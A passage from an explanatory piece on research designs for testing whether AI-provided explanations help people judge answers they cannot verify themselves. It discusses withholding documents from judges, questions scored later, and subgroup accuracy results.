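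Some questions, such as life choices and ethical judgements, have no agreed answers, and Ibrahim and colleagues argue that over-reliance may have more serious consequences for these. A researcher can only study questions with known answers and ask whether the results carry over to questions without them. Hullman and colleagues call any generalisation from a controlled experiment to the real world a "leap of faith", partly because people outside the laboratory have their own goals.

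A study can give better evidence about tasks that nobody can check by testing whether an explanation's benefit depends on the judge's ability. If the benefit shrinks steadily as people become less able to check the answer, there is little reason to expect it on those tasks. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, when people thought they might solve the problem with more time, accuracy was 13.6 points higher with the supporting rationale than with the answer alone, but only 4.5 points higher when they said they couldn't solve it. For the reasoning trace, the differences were 14.3 and 12.2 points. These subgroup comparisons are imprecise, but a larger study could look for the same pattern.

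Researchers can also make a task uncheckable by withholding information from the judge. For example, they could ask questions about a long document that the AI has read but the judge hasn't. The house-price experiment described earlier similarly disguised two features of each house. The researchers still know the answers, so they can easily calculate acceptance rates.

But lacking a document is different from lacking a skill. An explanation can supply the missing evidence by quoting the decisive sentence, but a quotation wouldn't teach the exam candidate to integrate by parts. These experiments can therefore show whether people make good use of evidence they get from an explanation, but not whether they would notice a flaw in reasoning they lack the skill to follow.

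A study can use questions whose answers will only be known later, such as whether a flight will be delayed or whether an experiment will succeed. Researchers can collect judgements now and score them when the result is known. Judges can't check the answer when they decide, so their situation is closer to that of someone whose task can never be checked. This works only for questions that will eventually have a known answer, which excludes most ethical advice.
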